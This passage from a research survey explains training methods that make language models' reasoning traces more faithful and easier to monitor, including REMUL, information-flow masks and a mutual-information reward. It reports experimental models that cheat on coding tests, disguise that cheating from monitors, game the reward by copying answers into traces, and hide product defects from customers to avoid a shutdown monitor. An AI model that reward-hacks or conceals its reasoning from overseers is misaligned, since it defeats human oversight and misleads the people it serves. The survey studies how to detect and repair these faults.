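| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| Agreement, then right answers (REMUL) | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Combining the rewards was worse than no training on both measures. REMUL improved both, but only by about 2 and 2.5 percentage points, and the researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for certain words. The traces also became shorter and received better legibility ratings.

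A speaker could game this reward by stating its answer in the opening lines, where every listener would see it. If the trained models had done this, they would have needed less of their traces to answer correctly, but by the researchers' measure they needed more. A more serious concern is that the listeners may all miss the same mistake. Using several different listeners helped, but the agreement reward does not penalise a mistake that all of them accept.

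The final stage may also undo some of the benefit. If a trace argues for the wrong answer, training the model to give the right one anyway teaches it to disregard its trace. This could be why the model acknowledged hints slightly less often after REMUL than after training on agreement alone.

### Blocking the route around the trace

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and alter how the model learns from it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the fact that a question can influence an answer in two ways. It can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can affect the answer directly. They tested four ways to weaken the direct route during training:

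- The update mask stops the answer from drawing on the question while the training step is computed.
- The gradient mask lets the answer draw on the question but prevents training from strengthening that connection.
- The trace-only gradient lets only the words of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so that the model learns to cope when that representation is unreliable.

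The model still sees the whole question when it writes its responses. Jia and colleagues tried the methods on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One task was arithmetic with a hint from a "Stanford professor" who was right three quarters of the time. Another was program repair, in which a model could pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs. The methods made such shortcuts more visible in the traces. In some settings they also made models trained on ordinary mathematics less likely to follow wrong hints.

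The masks take a lot of compute and memory on long traces, because they rule out a standard fast way of computing attention and need extra memory that grows with the square of the text's length. The other two methods avoid this.

Since the reward hasn't changed, a program that merely lists the expected outputs still earns the full reward. The training aims to make the model's trace reveal this trick, which helps a monitor but doesn't improve the program. The masks also leave an indirect route from the question to the answer. As the model writes its trace, its internal state at each word carries information about the question, and the answer can draw on that state. A hint could therefore reach the answer through these internal states without appearing in the text of the trace.

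The study also gives a reason to be cautious about measures of reliance. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from R1 did so in 54.3%. One obvious measure of reliance, how much the answer's probabilities change when the model can't see its trace, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures of how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's representation of the trace ranked them correctly. A comparison of two models proves little, but Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance also works by removing text, so it may have a similar bias.

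### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for carrying information about the output that follows it. Their method uses the group of responses that GRPO already generates for each problem, usually 16. For each response, they calculate

score = ln(probability of the output after its own trace ÷ average probability of that output after all the traces in the group).

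If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and an average probability of 0.2 across all the traces in the group, its score is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the score is zero. The average includes the output's own trace, so with 16 traces the score can't exceed ln 16, or about 2.77. The researchers divide the score by the output's length so that long outputs gain no advantage, and they cap the resulting reward.

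This reduces the reward for disguised cheating. In the mathematics task that accepts any negative number, a model might answer −50 regardless of what it writes in its trace. That answer is then about equally likely after every trace, so it gets no additional reward. To get that reward, the model must write something that makes −50 more likely than the other traces do, and a monitor may be able to see that text.

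Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the three tasks in which a monitor's penalty had led models to disguise their cheating. The coding model gradually stopped cheating, and the mathematics model never started. In formal translation, cheating became much less common but did not disappear. On coding and mathematics, the monitor ended up almost as accurate as when the researchers rewarded its accuracy directly, a method that requires knowing which outputs are cheating. The traces remained easy to read, and their completeness, scored from 0 to 4, rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in formal translation.

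#### Attempts to game the reward

The simplest way to make a trace predict the output is to write the output in it. To test whether models would do this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on science questions. In one version of the instructions, they told the model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and in another they explained the grader's formula and how to exploit it.

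| | Ordinary instructions | Told what earns reward | Told how to exploit the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with two or more copies of the answer | 3.8% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| Traces with an open attempt to game the reward | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Estimated information, in nats | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Right answers | 81.6% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

One trace contained a remark that its answer matched, followed by "That yields high MI" (mutual information). Copying has limited value because when every trace in a group contains the same answer, that answer is equally likely after each of them and the score is zero. The researchers do not consider the differences in estimated information meaningful, but the estimate was about a quarter higher where copying was most common, so copying may have helped a little.

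It is unclear how much this training reduces accuracy. With ordinary instructions, the model was about 10 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the task reward, which scored 91.4%. With the other two sets of instructions, the gap was less than 2 points.

### Repairing models that hide their reasoning

The same score can also be used in a separate stage of training, after a model's reasoning has become less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used it without any task reward and made two changes. They capped the scores at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. They also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

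In a December post about the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) point out that the method uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model against one. The model could still learn to mislead monitors in general, but training doesn't expose it to a particular one.

They tried the repair on two models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour. One was a coding model that had been trained against a monitor. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on invented documents. The documents taught it to hide product defects from customers and described a monitor that would trigger a shutdown if it detected such plans.

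| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all the tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor flags | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Responses that deny a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Such denials that the monitor flags | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Most of the coding improvement came from the model writing more traces of the kind that already led to correct code before the repair. The remaining cheating also became easier to detect, but the monitor still missed 63% of it. Before the repair, a trace passing the monitor was no evidence of honesty (a likelihood ratio of about 1.0), and the repair raised the ratio only to about 1.5.

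The share of programs that passed the visible tests fell from 97.5% to 75.2%. A developer who judged the repair by the original training score would conclude that it had damaged the model, even though it solved more than four times as many problems properly. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor flagged 54.5% of the cheating programs but also 20.1% of the others, and only 20.7% of all programs passed every test.

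A third trial partly repaired a model that had been trained to write shorter traces. On difficult science questions, this training had lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable the traces were from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The losses were small, so both recoveries amount to less than 0.2 points.

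The researchers had deliberately caused all three faults. No one knows whether the method would repair faults that arise by accident in much stronger models, or whether the improvement would last through further training.

### Reasoning that is informative but wrong

Anwar and colleagues illustrate their reward with a problem that also shows the reward's main limitation for someone checking an answer. A boy makes two snowballs, one twice as wide as the other, and each melts at a rate proportional to its surface area. How much of the smaller one is left when the larger one has lost half its volume?

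At that melting rate, both radii shrink by the same amount. If the radii start at 2 and 1, the larger snowball has lost half its volume when its radius reaches 2/∛2, or about 1.587. Both radii have then shrunk by about 0.413, so the smaller snowball has a radius of about 0.587. Since 0.587³ is about 0.2, about a fifth of its volume is left.

Without the mutual-information reward, the trained model's trace concluded that half was left, but its answer was −50. With the reward, both the trace and the answer were ½. The monitor correctly judged that the model wasn't cheating, but the answer was still wrong. A trace that makes the answer ½ very likely gets the same reward as an equally predictive trace that correctly derives ⅕.

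The reward still helps a reader who checks the steps, because the mistake that produced the answer is now in the text. It doesn't help a reader who judges only whether the trace leads smoothly to the answer, and that reader may even find wrong answers more convincing.

These methods can make a model rely more on its reasoning or make that reasoning easier to follow, but none of them directly rewards valid steps. The table shows what each one encourages.

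| Method | Right answer | Valid reasoning | Reliance | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | Yes | Only where the verifier detects flaws | No | Yes, and people judged solutions better |
| Solver and translator | Yes, in the solver | Only where the verifier detects flaws | No | Yes, but without a test on people |
| Expert traces before RL | Yes | Only by imitation | Indirectly | Indirectly |
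| Causal-importance reward | Yes, with the outcome reward | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Sufficiency reward | Yes, with the outcome reward | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| REMUL | Yes, in a separate stage | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| Information-flow methods | Yes, with the usual reward | No | Yes | No |
| Mutual-information reward | Only with a task reward | No | Yes | No, though it stayed high |
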